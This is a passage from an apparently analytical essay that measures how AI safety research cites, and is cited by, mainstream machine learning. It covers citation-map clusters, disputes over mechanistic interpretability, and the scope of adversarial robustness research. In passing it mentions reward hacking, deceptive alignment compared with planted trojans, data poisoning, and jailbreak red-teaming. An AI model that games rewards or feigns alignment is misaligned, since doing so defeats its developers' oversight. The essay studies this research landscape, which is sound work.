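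Toner and Acharya repeated some of the searches with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. They inferred that Chinese researchers on these topics either publish in English or cite enough English-language work to be grouped in the same clusters.

### Cluster #54141

In an appendix, Toner and Acharya describe another cluster they found during the search. Cluster #54141 had 1,268 papers, 41% of which they judged relevant to AI safety. It failed their criteria because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. They call it a "grab bag" of philosophical work on AI risk, some technical safety research, studies of public opinion and general futurism.

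Its most cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* (2005), a popular book predicting that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a technical paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, came second. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came third and is about the dangers of AI much smarter than people. *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, came fourth.

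It is odd company for that paper. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in machine learning research. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, the paper set out five problems:

- side effects that nobody wanted;
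- reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers meant;
- oversight of systems too complex for people to check fully;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without dangerous trials;
- distributional shift, when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning.

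The paper's place on the map doesn't mean that machine learning researchers ignored it. The algorithm puts each paper in exactly one cluster. A paper with 1,000 citations might get 200 from one cluster on AI risk and 20 from each of 40 technical clusters. The algorithm would probably put it in the risk cluster, because it has ten times as many links to that cluster as to any other, even though 80% of its citations come from outside. A research agenda that covers five different problems is the kind of paper this could happen to.

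The cluster suggests that the literature on AI risk occupied a different place from the technical topics. Books and essays about superintelligence had closer links with philosophy and futurism than with the study of adversarial examples. The usual complaint about isolation fits this literature better than it fits the other eight clusters, which together were twelve times as large. However, Toner and Acharya think many papers cited *Mind Children* only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for computers and vice versa. Those papers could be in the cluster without being about risk.

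Juric and colleagues had found a similar division two years earlier with a keyword search. Most of the technical safety papers they found appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications* (249 papers) and *IEEE Access* (237), which are general applied computing journals. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off), which they considered longer-term concerns, attracted far fewer papers. They added that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, where ideas are harder to share and others are more likely to reinvent them.

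### More recent figures

The CSET study is out of date because the centre rebuilt its map in August 2021, before the study was published, and the original clusters no longer exist. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has since published larger counts, using a program that classifies articles one at a time.

| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
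|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 33 | 16 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 28 | 16 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | just under 3% | not given | not given |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from its *Still a drop in the bucket*. The third is a calculation from two newer ETO pages. The ETO Research Almanac lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies just under two million AI articles.

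Comparing one edition with the next is risky. In the 2018–2023 data, Americans contributed to 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. A year later the figure was 11,829, although American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 according to the same page. Better records of authors' affiliations probably explain much of the drop, and similar revisions may have affected the other numbers.

ETO's share is two or three times CSET's mainly because ETO counts different things. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their job with minimal harmful side effects in real conditions, and says this definition is deliberately broad. It includes bias, explainability, robustness, testing and much research on human-computer interaction. The prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety research that ETO identified had themes such as data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data),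 algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and the detection of inputs unlike those seen in training. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe would consider little of this part of their field, and some fairness researchers would object to having their work called safety research.

Under that definition, safety articles get an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This is decent evidence that people read research on these topics, though we can't tell from it who the readers are.

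The average also depends heavily on a few articles. The Almanac identifies the most cited tenth of safety articles from each year. Of the 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 1,643 are in that group, and they average 235 citations each. That works out to 14% of the articles receiving 68% of the citations, with the rest averaging about 18. Citations are just as uneven in other parts of AI, so it would be unfair to compare that 18, which excludes the most cited articles, with the general average of 16, which includes them. A Citation Success Index would show whether the typical safety article is cited more than the typical AI article, but ETO doesn't publish one.

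ETO's current map is less useful for testing whether safety research is isolated than the one Toner and Acharya used. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that the clusters, now nearly 92,000, are based on both citations and similar wording in titles and abstracts. ETO added wording because citations alone sometimes grouped papers on very different subjects. The new clusters are easier to interpret, but two groups of researchers who use the same vocabulary and never cite each other can now land in one cluster. People who accuse safety researchers of reinventing existing methods are describing this situation. The map that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made from shared terms alone has the same limitation.

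Since July 2026, anyone has been able to download data on the new clusters, including their leading papers (see ETO's *Documentation* for the release), and could use it to repeat most of Toner and Acharya's search. To study isolation, it would also be useful to know which other clusters cite each safety cluster most. ETO calculates this for its Research Cluster Dataset but doesn't list it among the fields in the download.

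### Who cites "Concrete Problems"

Looking at what cites one well-known paper is the most direct way to find out whether outsiders read safety research. By 2026 Google Scholar listed about 5,000 works citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, up from 3,661 at an earlier count. Google Scholar's counts tend to be high, but this would be an exceptional number on any database for a paper released as a preprint.

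The paper is missing from the main statistics on AI safety described so far, even though it is the work most often credited with turning worries about AI risk into a technical programme. It fell outside Toner and Acharya's eight clusters, and studies of conference proceedings leave out preprints. ETO's averages begin with articles from 2017, so they don't include the paper's thousands of citations, and ETO's definition ordinarily excludes research agendas anyway.

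Even if all 5,000 citations on Google Scholar came from the 56,000 or so articles from 2019 to 2024 that ETO counts as safety research, fewer than one in ten of those articles would cite the paper. The true share must be lower, because Google Scholar also counts citations from before 2019 and after 2024, and presumably from many papers that ETO would not call safety research. Evidently, most people who write about bias, explainability or adversarial attacks don't cite it. This agrees with the older map, where the technical topics and the literature on AI risk were in different places.

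The people who cite *Concrete Problems* are also a very different group from the researchers represented in a hand-picked canon. One such canon, assembled for a study of co-authorship, contains 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Its compilers started from landmark works, followed leads on social media, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and checked the result against reading lists. *Concrete Problems* is one of the 200, but even if the other 199 all cited it, they would make up only 4% of the works that do. A study confined to the canon would show how the field's recognised insiders relate to one another, but would miss nearly everyone else who cites the paper.

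There seems to be no published breakdown of the other 96% by field. These papers may include mainstream machine learning papers, work on ethics and law, and safety papers that no reading list included. Two people could find out with little work by labeling a random sample of 400 citing papers by field and by the purpose of the citation. The resulting percentages would be accurate to within about five points.

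## What safety researchers cite

Overall citation rates can't show whether a paper omits the earlier work closest to its main idea, so individual papers have to be compared with that work. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for mechanistic interpretability, a field that developed largely among people worried about AI risk. Critics say its researchers overlooked earlier work on the same problems, especially NLP interpretability, an older line of research on the inner workings of language models published mostly at natural language processing conferences.

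### Casper's list of renamed ideas

In a 2023 online essay, Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, warned interpretability researchers in AI safety against "reinventing, renaming, and repeating" work that others had already done. Casper had recently co-written a survey of interpretability methods. Of its 21 subsections, only one was about circuits, the small groups of network components that interested the safety community most, and only four drew substantially on that community's work. Casper had also often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start on projects and not spend much time reading the literature.

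The essay matched ideas from safety research with earlier work.

| Idea in safety research | Earlier work that Casper compared it with |
|---|---|
| Working out what algorithm a network has learned | Program synthesis and translation between programming languages |
| Finding parts of a network that can be removed without affecting a task | Network compression |
| "Polysemanticity" and "superposition" | Research on "entanglement" since 2012 |
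| A 2022 method that makes neurons in a layer compete | Lateral inhibition, which the image classifier AlexNet used in 2012 |
| "Contrast consistent search", a 2022 method for detecting dishonest answers | Contrastive probing |
| Detecting deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals | Detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model |

Casper documented the third pair most fully. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and car bonnets, and superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were studying the same kind of mixing in 2012 under the name "entanglement", and enough research followed to fill a survey. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues even used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for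 word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. In two influential papers from 2017 and 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues hardly engaged with the entanglement research, although Casper thought a 2022 paper did much better.

Casper's criticisms differ among the other pairs, so the table does not show six cases of ignorance. Casper brought up program synthesis to point out that another field already had textbooks on why the task is hard, and did not claim that anyone there had published the safety researchers' results. On trojans, Casper said that many safety researchers understood the connection and were doing excellent work on it. The complaint about contrast consistent search was partly about its name and partly about a paper that used a probe without citing the research on probes.

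### The replies

Some readers agreed and added examples. One pointed to causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's procedure for testing an explanation of a network by swapping internal values that the explanation treats as interchangeable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had been developing a closely related theory, causal abstraction, since 2020, and the reader doubted that safety researchers had engaged with it deeply.

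Others thought Casper had overstated the case. One called it "far too strong" to say that people who reverse-engineer networks are reinventing program synthesis, and noted that many sciences have learned about hard problems by solving toy ones. Casper replied that work on toy problems should eventually produce competitive engineering tools, and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend toward them. Another reader objected to the comparison between deception and trojans, because a trojan makes a model behave very differently when a certain cue appears, while deception depends more on how the model reasons and may not change its behaviour as obviously.

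The most general defence was that it is normal for separate groups to explore the same problem under different names. The reader who made it said that academics joke about the colleague who always complains that you failed to cite their favourite work. This reader argued that literatures are too large and messy for anyone to cover completely, that two papers on the same topic seldom do the same technical thing, and that starting afresh can help a field. The reader accepted that isolation would be harmful if it caused confusion or wasted work, but wanted Casper to show that it had by naming a result presented as new and the earlier paper that contained it.

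That is a reasonable standard, and Casper's list only partly meets it. The 2016 paper shows that the vocabulary existed earlier, but not that the later findings about neurons did. Casper answered that missing credit mattered less than the resulting confusion and redundant work, and said the different terminology had confused Casper personally. Casper also said that the entanglement researchers, unlike the safety community, had produced useful ways to train networks to be easier to interpret. If so, the separation did harm, but the exchange gives no example of a project that failed or took longer because of it.

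### Two communities studying language models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a fuller history and traces the dispute to an accident of timing. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had an interpretability track. That same year, Olah, who had earlier co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models. Interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. Many researchers had come to distrust these maps, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the new work from them.

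Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the approach as novel and important within computer vision. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where others were already pursuing similar aims. Many of the newcomers who followed came from outside NLP or even machine learning, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that this community existed.

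Saphra and Wiegreffe describe several methods that they say the newcomers reinvented or took over with their known weaknesses:

- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal values. NLP researchers used probes from 2016 and soon found that, without proper controls, a probe could seem to extract more from random values than from a trained model. Newer probes in mechanistic work inherit many of the same criticisms.
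- **Single neurons.** Between 2017 and 2020, NLP researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias. Circuit research has similar aims and faces similar objections to explaining a large model by its parts.
- **Directions in a model's internal space.** The word2vec papers of 2013 popularized arithmetic on word embeddings. Later methods steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal values.
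- **Sparse codes.** Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into a larger set of features with only a few active at once, became very popular after Anthropic published promising results in 2023. NLP researchers had been working on sparse representations since at least 2018.
- **Activation patching.** This method copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had used it in 2020.

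The resemblance isn't complete, and Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge advances. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads (the components that move information between words) whose behaviour was predictable. Anthropic's work on "induction heads" explained how pairs of heads interact to continue a repeated pattern. Mechanistic researchers also intervened in the model more often to confirm what an attention head did.

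Once mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the ignored work included direct precedents and improved baselines, which are existing methods to compare a new one with.

They also suggest why the gap persists. Popular tutorials and guides often start their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, and they cite a podcast, a reading list and a collection of links as examples. A newcomer who learns the field from these will not come across the probing papers of 2016 to 2020, and so will not cite them. This is plausible, but nobody has checked how many authors learned the field this way or whether those authors cite less of the older work.

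Counting citations between the two communities requires deciding who belongs to which. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors' networks and background. A paper is mechanistic if those authors entered through the mechanistic or alignment community, and belongs to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. This suits a cultural history but would bias a citation study. People tend to cite those they know, so groups defined by personal networks will probably look separate in their citations too.

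The rule also hides some collaboration. Belinkov co-authored a 2024 paper on finding circuits with sparse features, which Saphra and Wiegreffe list among mechanistic work.

Casper's essay and *Mechanistic?* both argue from examples. Neither reports how many mechanistic papers it examined or what share left out an important precedent, and one could find striking omissions in any large field. Some evidence also suggests that neglect of NLP was common across machine learning. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Mechanistic interpretability started in computer vision, so its early researchers may have picked up this habit from machine learning in general rather than from AI safety.

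### A count of two reference lists

Counting references can show whether the pattern appears in at least one prominent mechanistic interpretability paper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, reviews the field's unsolved problems. Many of its nearly thirty authors worked at AI companies or safety organizations such as Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and FAR AI. Its reference list can be compared with that of *Mechanistic?*, whose authors come from NLP interpretability.

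The table below is a hand count of references whose first author's surname begins with A to S. It uses the date and outlet printed in each reference list, includes duplicates and leaves out one unsigned legal text.

| | *Mechanistic?* | *Open Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| References counted | 199 | 378 |
| Dated before 2021 | 92 (46%) | 118 (31%) |
| Before 2021 and from an ACL conference, workshop or journal | 34 (17%) | 16 (4%) |
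| Posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | 5 (3%) | 32 (8%) |
| Company and laboratory web pages | 7 (4%) | about 20 (5%) |
| Preprints | 23 (12%) | about 100 (26%) |
| Everything else, mainly conference papers and journal articles | 164 (82%) | about 226 (60%) |

These two papers are an illustration and can't represent either community. They also have different purposes, since a history needs old references and a review of open problems needs recent ones. *Open Problems* also came out later, so it had more recent work to cite. But the *Mechanistic?* list includes 15 tweets, all from 2023 or 2024, that serve mostly as evidence about the dispute. Without them, half of its references would date from before 2021. Stopping at S makes little difference for that paper, because 109 of the 233 references in its full list (47%) are from before 2021.

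The outlet figures depend on how each team fills in its references. *Open Problems* lists the GPT-3 paper as a preprint, while *Mechanistic?* lists it under NeurIPS, where it also appeared. For Anthropic's paper on induction heads, *Open Problems* cites a preprint and *Mechanistic?* cites a company page. Such differences must account for some of the large gap in preprints. The gap in forum posts is harder to explain this way, because most of the posts have no other version in either list.

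*Open Problems* clearly doesn't treat the subject as beginning in 2021, since nearly a third of its references are older than that. But much of this older work comes from computer vision, neuroscience and statistics, including a 1906 paper on reflexes in dogs. Only 16 of the 118 older references are to ACL venues, compared with 34 of 92 in *Mechanistic?*. This difference doesn't show up in the dates alone or in the overall share of outside work.

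Critics say the field neglects particular precedents. Saphra and Wiegreffe name seven papers, published between 2018 and 2023, to show that NLP researchers had a longstanding interest in sparse representations. *Open Problems* discusses sparse methods at length but cites none of the seven. It does cite a 2013 machine learning paper on sparse autoencoders, so it didn't present the idea as new.

The review cites the probing literature better. It includes one of the 2016 papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe name as pioneers, a well-known 2019 paper on control experiments, and Belinkov's 2022 review of probing's shortcomings. It also cites two 2015 papers on what word embeddings encode that are not in the *Mechanistic?* list. This small sample gives some support to the charge of neglect for sparse methods, but little for probing.

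### Omission and ignorance

A reference list doesn't show why an author left out a relevant paper, or whether they read the ones they cited. They may never have heard of the missing paper, or they may have thought it too distant from their own work, preferred a later source, or run out of room. They may also have copied a reference from another paper without reading the work.

*Open Problems* omits research on entanglement that Casper, one of its authors, knew about. In 2023 Casper had criticized others for neglecting this research, and had pointed to Bengio's 2012 paper, Arora's from 2016, a 2019 paper by Max Losch and colleagues, and a 2022 survey. The review cites none of the four. It does cite the survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote, which has a section on the subject, and the authors may have thought that sufficient. An outsider with only the reference list could easily have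 concluded that nobody on the team had heard of this research.

Olah's papers are similar. The 2020 paper mentioned entanglement without citing any work on it, though Casper thought its authors knew the literature. That is a failure to give credit and point readers to useful work, not an unknowing rediscovery.

There is less evidence on whether researchers cite papers they haven't read. One small sign is that the *Open Problems* entry for the 1906 paper on dogs ends with the leftover text "185 citations as of [insert current date]". Someone evidently pasted the entry in from elsewhere without checking it. Whoever cited the paper may still have read it, but the entry alone is poor evidence that they did.

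A missing experiment is usually stronger evidence of ignorance than a missing reference. Researchers who knew of a better version of their method would probably compare their results with it, since reviewers and readers would want the comparison. This makes the complaint about missing baselines more serious than a complaint about credit. Repeating a known mistake, such as training a probe without the controls that others introduced in 2019, would also suggest ignorance. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are. One way would be to take a random sample of mechanistic papers, have specialists in NLP interpretability list the closest precedents for each, and then ask the researchers whether they knew of them.

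### Signs that the communities have moved closer

When Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024, many NLP researchers had started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attributed this partly to students, grants and attention, and warned that a shared name could hide a continuing division. They found it more promising that established NLP researchers often spoke at mechanistic workshops. But mechanistic researchers who had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences were still not submitting to specialized NLP venues. One obstacle they named, an ACL policy on preprints, was no longer in force.

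That seems to have started changing almost at once. *Open Problems* cites three papers from the November 2024 BlackboxNLP workshop that Nanda or his frequent co-author Arthur Conmy co-wrote. The review's authors include Geiger, whose work on causal abstraction Casper's reader thought the safety community had neglected, and Mor Geva, who has published regularly at ACL conferences. Sharkey and colleagues also cite *Mechanistic?* and accept that the field's name has partly cultural origins, but they define the field by its technical aim of explaining how networks generalize.

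Later surveys disagree about how widely the term "mechanistic" has been adopted. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics had not broadly adopted it, which conflicts with Saphra and Wiegreffe's impression that it had come to cover the whole field. The survey also recounts the clash, including the charge of rediscovery and the reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes previously scattered communities as increasingly converging under the term. It deliberately traces current methods to work from before 2020, and connects the argument over whether attention explains a model's behaviour to older arguments about saliency maps.

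*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, another review from 2026, starts later, covering work from 2018 onwards with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026. It excludes "outdated works" unless they matter to the field's foundations or recent methods. The review starts several years earlier than the guides that Saphra and Wiegreffe complained about and includes the first BlackboxNLP workshop, but still leaves out the first probing papers unless the reviewers make an exception for them.

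Surveys are weak evidence, however, because they are meant to cover a literature. It would be more convincing if ordinary experimental papers on circuits or sparse autoencoders cited a growing share of work from ACL venues each year, but no one seems to have published a count.

### Other parts of safety research

Readers of Casper's essay said they saw the same problem elsewhere. One said that value learning, where a system infers what people want from their behaviour, overlaps with inverse reinforcement learning, an established research area with much the same goal. Another said that writers on the Alignment Forum mostly relied on Judea Pearl's textbook to understand causality and missed most of the valuable work since.

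The second complaint led to an argument similar to the one about interpretability. The reader had compared finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to causality popular on the forum, with academic research on finding causal variables that nobody has specified in advance. When challenged to show that academics had already done the same thing, the reader said that the frameworks were different but addressed the same question. The reader thought people were unlikely to come up with something new on that question if they hadn't read hundreds of other researchers on it.

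These are impressions from a handful of people. No published study appears to count outgoing citations for value learning, control, dangerous-capability tests or any other branch of safety research. Safety researchers do use some mainstream work. They have drawn on a 1998 paper about a simulated bicycle rider to show how a badly chosen reward can lead to unintended behaviour. But researchers can cite a well-known example like this and still miss the closest technical precedents, so a useful count would need specialists from the neighbouring field to identify those precedents.

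## Adversarial robustness and what counts as safety research

Any count of safety researchers' references depends heavily on whether robustness papers are treated as safety research. Much robustness research is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. The two papers that made the topic popular are among the most cited in machine learning, and neither gives AI risk as a reason for the work.

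### How the topic began

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that an image classifier recognised correctly, including a school bus and a white dog, and searched for tiny pixel changes that would make it answer "ostrich". They always found such changes, and a person can hardly see them. Random noise is much less effective. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits barely readable, but changes less than a tenth as large, chosen to mislead it, reduced its accuracy to zero.

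Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this happens because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. Then:

change in the sum = ε × m × n

An image can have many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a different answer.

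"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (Szegedy et al.) and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al.) both aim to understand neural networks. The first examines how a network that does well on new images can fail on near-copies of images it gets right, and it doesn't discuss attackers. The second tries to explain this flaw and use it to improve training. Adding altered digits to a network's training reduced its error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of altered digits, compared with 89.4% without the extra training. The paper concludes that labelling test data correctly doesn't show that a model understands its task. Many safety researchers would share that worry, but the paper presents it as a reason to develop better training methods.

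Szegedy and colleagues also reported that single neurons in a network's upper layers are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later worked on closely related questions, so some of the paper's citations may be unrelated to robustness.

### The size of the literature

The three robustness clusters that Toner and Acharya found on CSET's citation map differ in size and subject.

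| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Share judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Creating adversarial examples and defending against them | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden backdoors, with some work on cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems, with some work on adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

These figures imply about 5,600 relevant papers, or 44% of the relevant papers in all eight safety clusters. The three clusters had almost no papers from before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017.

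"Relevant" here means that a paper is about robustness. Toner and Acharya relied less on topic alone for "disentanglement", which trains models to represent real-world concepts separately. They judged only 12% of that cluster relevant because the work tends to make models easier to interpret but often has another main aim. Judging robustness papers by their aims would have complicated those figures too, since Goodfellow and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary images as well as resistance to altered ones.

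Toner and Acharya reported over 6,000 citations for Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. *Ian Goodfellow*, a profile on the academic ranking website Academic Influence, lists 12,890 citations for that paper and 10,943 for Szegedy and colleagues' paper. The profile doesn't give a date or a database for these counts, and today's totals are probably higher.

A related 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, on how to evaluate the robustness of neural networks, had 11,403 Google Scholar citations in June 2025. It was then the most cited paper from leading computer security conferences since 1980, according to the ranking *Influential Security Papers*. Its count was about 73 times the average for its year and more than twice the roughly 5,000 citations that Google Scholar listed for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2026.

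ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page counts 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a Chinese organisation. That is 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. It's unclear how many of these are among the roughly 56,000 safety articles from the same period, but if ETO's broad definition of safety includes nearly all of them, this topic makes up more than half of safety research.

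### How the label changes the rates

A study could classify adversarial robustness papers by topic, which would make them all safety research. It could instead classify them by motive and include only those written out of concern about AI risk. That would exclude the two founding papers and probably most of the others, though nobody seems to have counted.

Classifying papers by topic or by motive changes how a single citation is counted. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and five co-authors cite Goodfellow and colleagues' training method as a partial remedy for learned reward functions that a system could fool. This counts as one safety paper citing another if papers are classified by topic, but as a safety paper citing mainstream machine learning if they are classified by motive.

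Under the narrower definition, some robustness papers move from inside the field to outside it. This can raise the outside share of a safety-motivated paper's references and citations, but not lower it. The rates for the whole field can rise or fall, because the robustness papers' own references and citations are no longer counted.

The invented corpus of 1,000 papers shows how much this can matter. Suppose only 20 of its 80 safety papers are safety-motivated, and the other 60 are robustness papers written for other reasons. The 20 safety-motivated papers make 600 references: 150 to one another, 60 to the robustness papers and 390 to the other 920 papers. The robustness papers cite the 20 only ten times. As before, the 920 papers make 828 references to the 80 safety papers. The 20 safety-motivated papers receive 40 of those references in the table's second column and 207, their proportional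 share, in the third.

| | By topic | By motive, if the 920 papers mostly cite robustness | By motive, if the 920 papers cite both kinds equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing rate | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Incoming rate | 53% | 25% | 59% |
| Outside papers' citing of safety, relative to the size baseline | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The outgoing rate hardly changes, but the incoming rate depends heavily on which safety papers outsiders cite. Classifying papers only by topic doesn't distinguish the second column from the third, so a finding that mainstream researchers read safety research could rest almost entirely on citations to robustness papers. A careful study would report the rates with and without robustness papers, as it would for a single very highly cited paper.

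Whether including famous papers makes safety look more open depends on how many of the papers citing them are also included. Toner and Acharya's three robustness clusters contained 6,154 papers, about as many as the citations they reported for Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. Researchers working on adversarial examples are the most likely to cite that paper, so a large part of its citations could come from inside safety research if the field is defined by topic. If a study instead defined safety research by a short reading list that included the founding papers but not the thousands that followed, nearly all of the same citations would count as coming from outside.

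Some citations to robustness papers must also come from computer security researchers. Carlini and Wagner, for example, published at a security conference. These citations come from outside AI safety, but they aren't evidence that mainstream machine learning researchers read safety research.

### Robustness in safety agendas

The main argument for classifying by topic is that people who define AI safety have repeatedly included robustness. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises a 2018 scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divides safety into three parts: specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness, and assurance (understanding and controlling the system). It illustrates a robustness failure with a robotic vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it encountered nothing similar in training. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes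 a 2022 agenda in which Hendrycks and colleagues call for AI that is resilient to both adversaries and unfamiliar situations.

*Concrete Problems* gives less support to this argument. The robustness problem it names is distributional shift, as when a robot that learned to clean offices starts work in a factory. Adversarial examples come up only in the discussion of reward hacking. A neural network that scores a system's performance may wrongly give a bad outcome a very high score, and a system trained to maximise its score may find that outcome. Amodei and colleagues treat resistance to adversarial examples as a remedy for only some cases of reward hacking. They also limit their subject to accidents, and list attacks by malicious adversaries as a related problem, separate from the five they discuss.

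Classifying papers by topic rather than motive also has practical advantages. A defence that works is useful whatever its inventors were worried about. Two people reading an abstract can usually agree on whether it is about adversarial examples, but they may have to guess why the authors wrote the paper. Authors could leave AI risk out of a conference submission because they expect sceptical reviewers, or mention it because a funder cares about it.

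### Attackers who follow the rules

The best-known criticism of this literature came from within the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, objected to papers that claimed to make systems more secure but studied unrealistic attackers. It cited 70 papers that treated resistance to restricted changes as a gain in security. Most such work assumed that the attacker receives an image at random and may alter it only within a small fixed limit.

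Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture to try to get past automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Other researchers had already shown that 18 defences against invisible changes were weaker than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues then tested a leading defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the usual rules. It failed completely once they allowed obvious changes that left the digit readable.

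According to Gilmer and colleagues, the small-change version in Goodfellow's earlier paper was intended as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow, who was less critical than his co-authors, added a note defending research on small changes as basic research when it reveals how networks work or fail.

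This criticism is about security, so it only partly answers what counts as safety research. Reward hacking, as described in *Concrete Problems*, needs no human attacker or invisible change, because the system being trained finds the errors itself. But a defence that works only against small changes probably wouldn't help much there either. That is a good reason to doubt that most of the 4,406 papers in the largest cluster made AI systems safer, but not to stop calling them robustness research, since a failed defence is still an attempt at one. Classifying papers by whether they helped would be a third method, and much harder than the other two.

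In 2022, Toner and Acharya raised the related worry that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect other robustness problems. If so, a count by topic would show safety research growing quickly even though some problems on its own agendas received little attention.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe isolation within mainstream research. Computer security researchers had studied attacks on spam filters and malware detectors for years, and Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks on classifiers shortly before Szegedy and colleagues did. Yet research on small changes to inputs mostly developed without close links to that earlier work. NLP researchers make much the same complaint about mechanistic interpretability. People worried about AI risk are evidently not the only ones who neglect earlier work, so a citation study that found such neglect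 among them would need a comparison with other young topics.

### From images to language models

Attacks on language models are often prompts that get a chatbot to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker can usually write anything, which is closer to the realistic conditions that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study. Silva's scheme counts this kind of red-teaming as safety research but excludes general work on robustness, so a red-teaming paper that cites Goodfellow and colleagues is citing work outside safety. Toner and Acharya's scheme would count the cited work as safety research.

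There seems to be no published count of how often papers on language model attacks still cite the image literature. If they cite it regularly, recent safety research has a strong link to mainstream machine learning that classifying papers by topic would hide. If they rarely cite it, the older papers' huge citation totals are weak evidence about the field today.

Adversarial examples probably make up a shrinking share of American safety research. According to ETO, American output on adversarial machine learning fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while China's rose by 105%. American output on safety as a whole grew by 66% over the same years.

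## Human feedback: a safety method in general use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximise a reward predicted by a second model, which is trained on people's judgements. Its history is almost the opposite of adversarial robustness's. Researchers who cited worries about AI risk wrote the paper that most later work builds on, and AI companies then adopted the method to train chatbots. If any citations show safety research influencing mainstream machine learning, citations of that paper should. It is less clear whether mainstream researchers also took up the worries about AI risk.

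### How the method works

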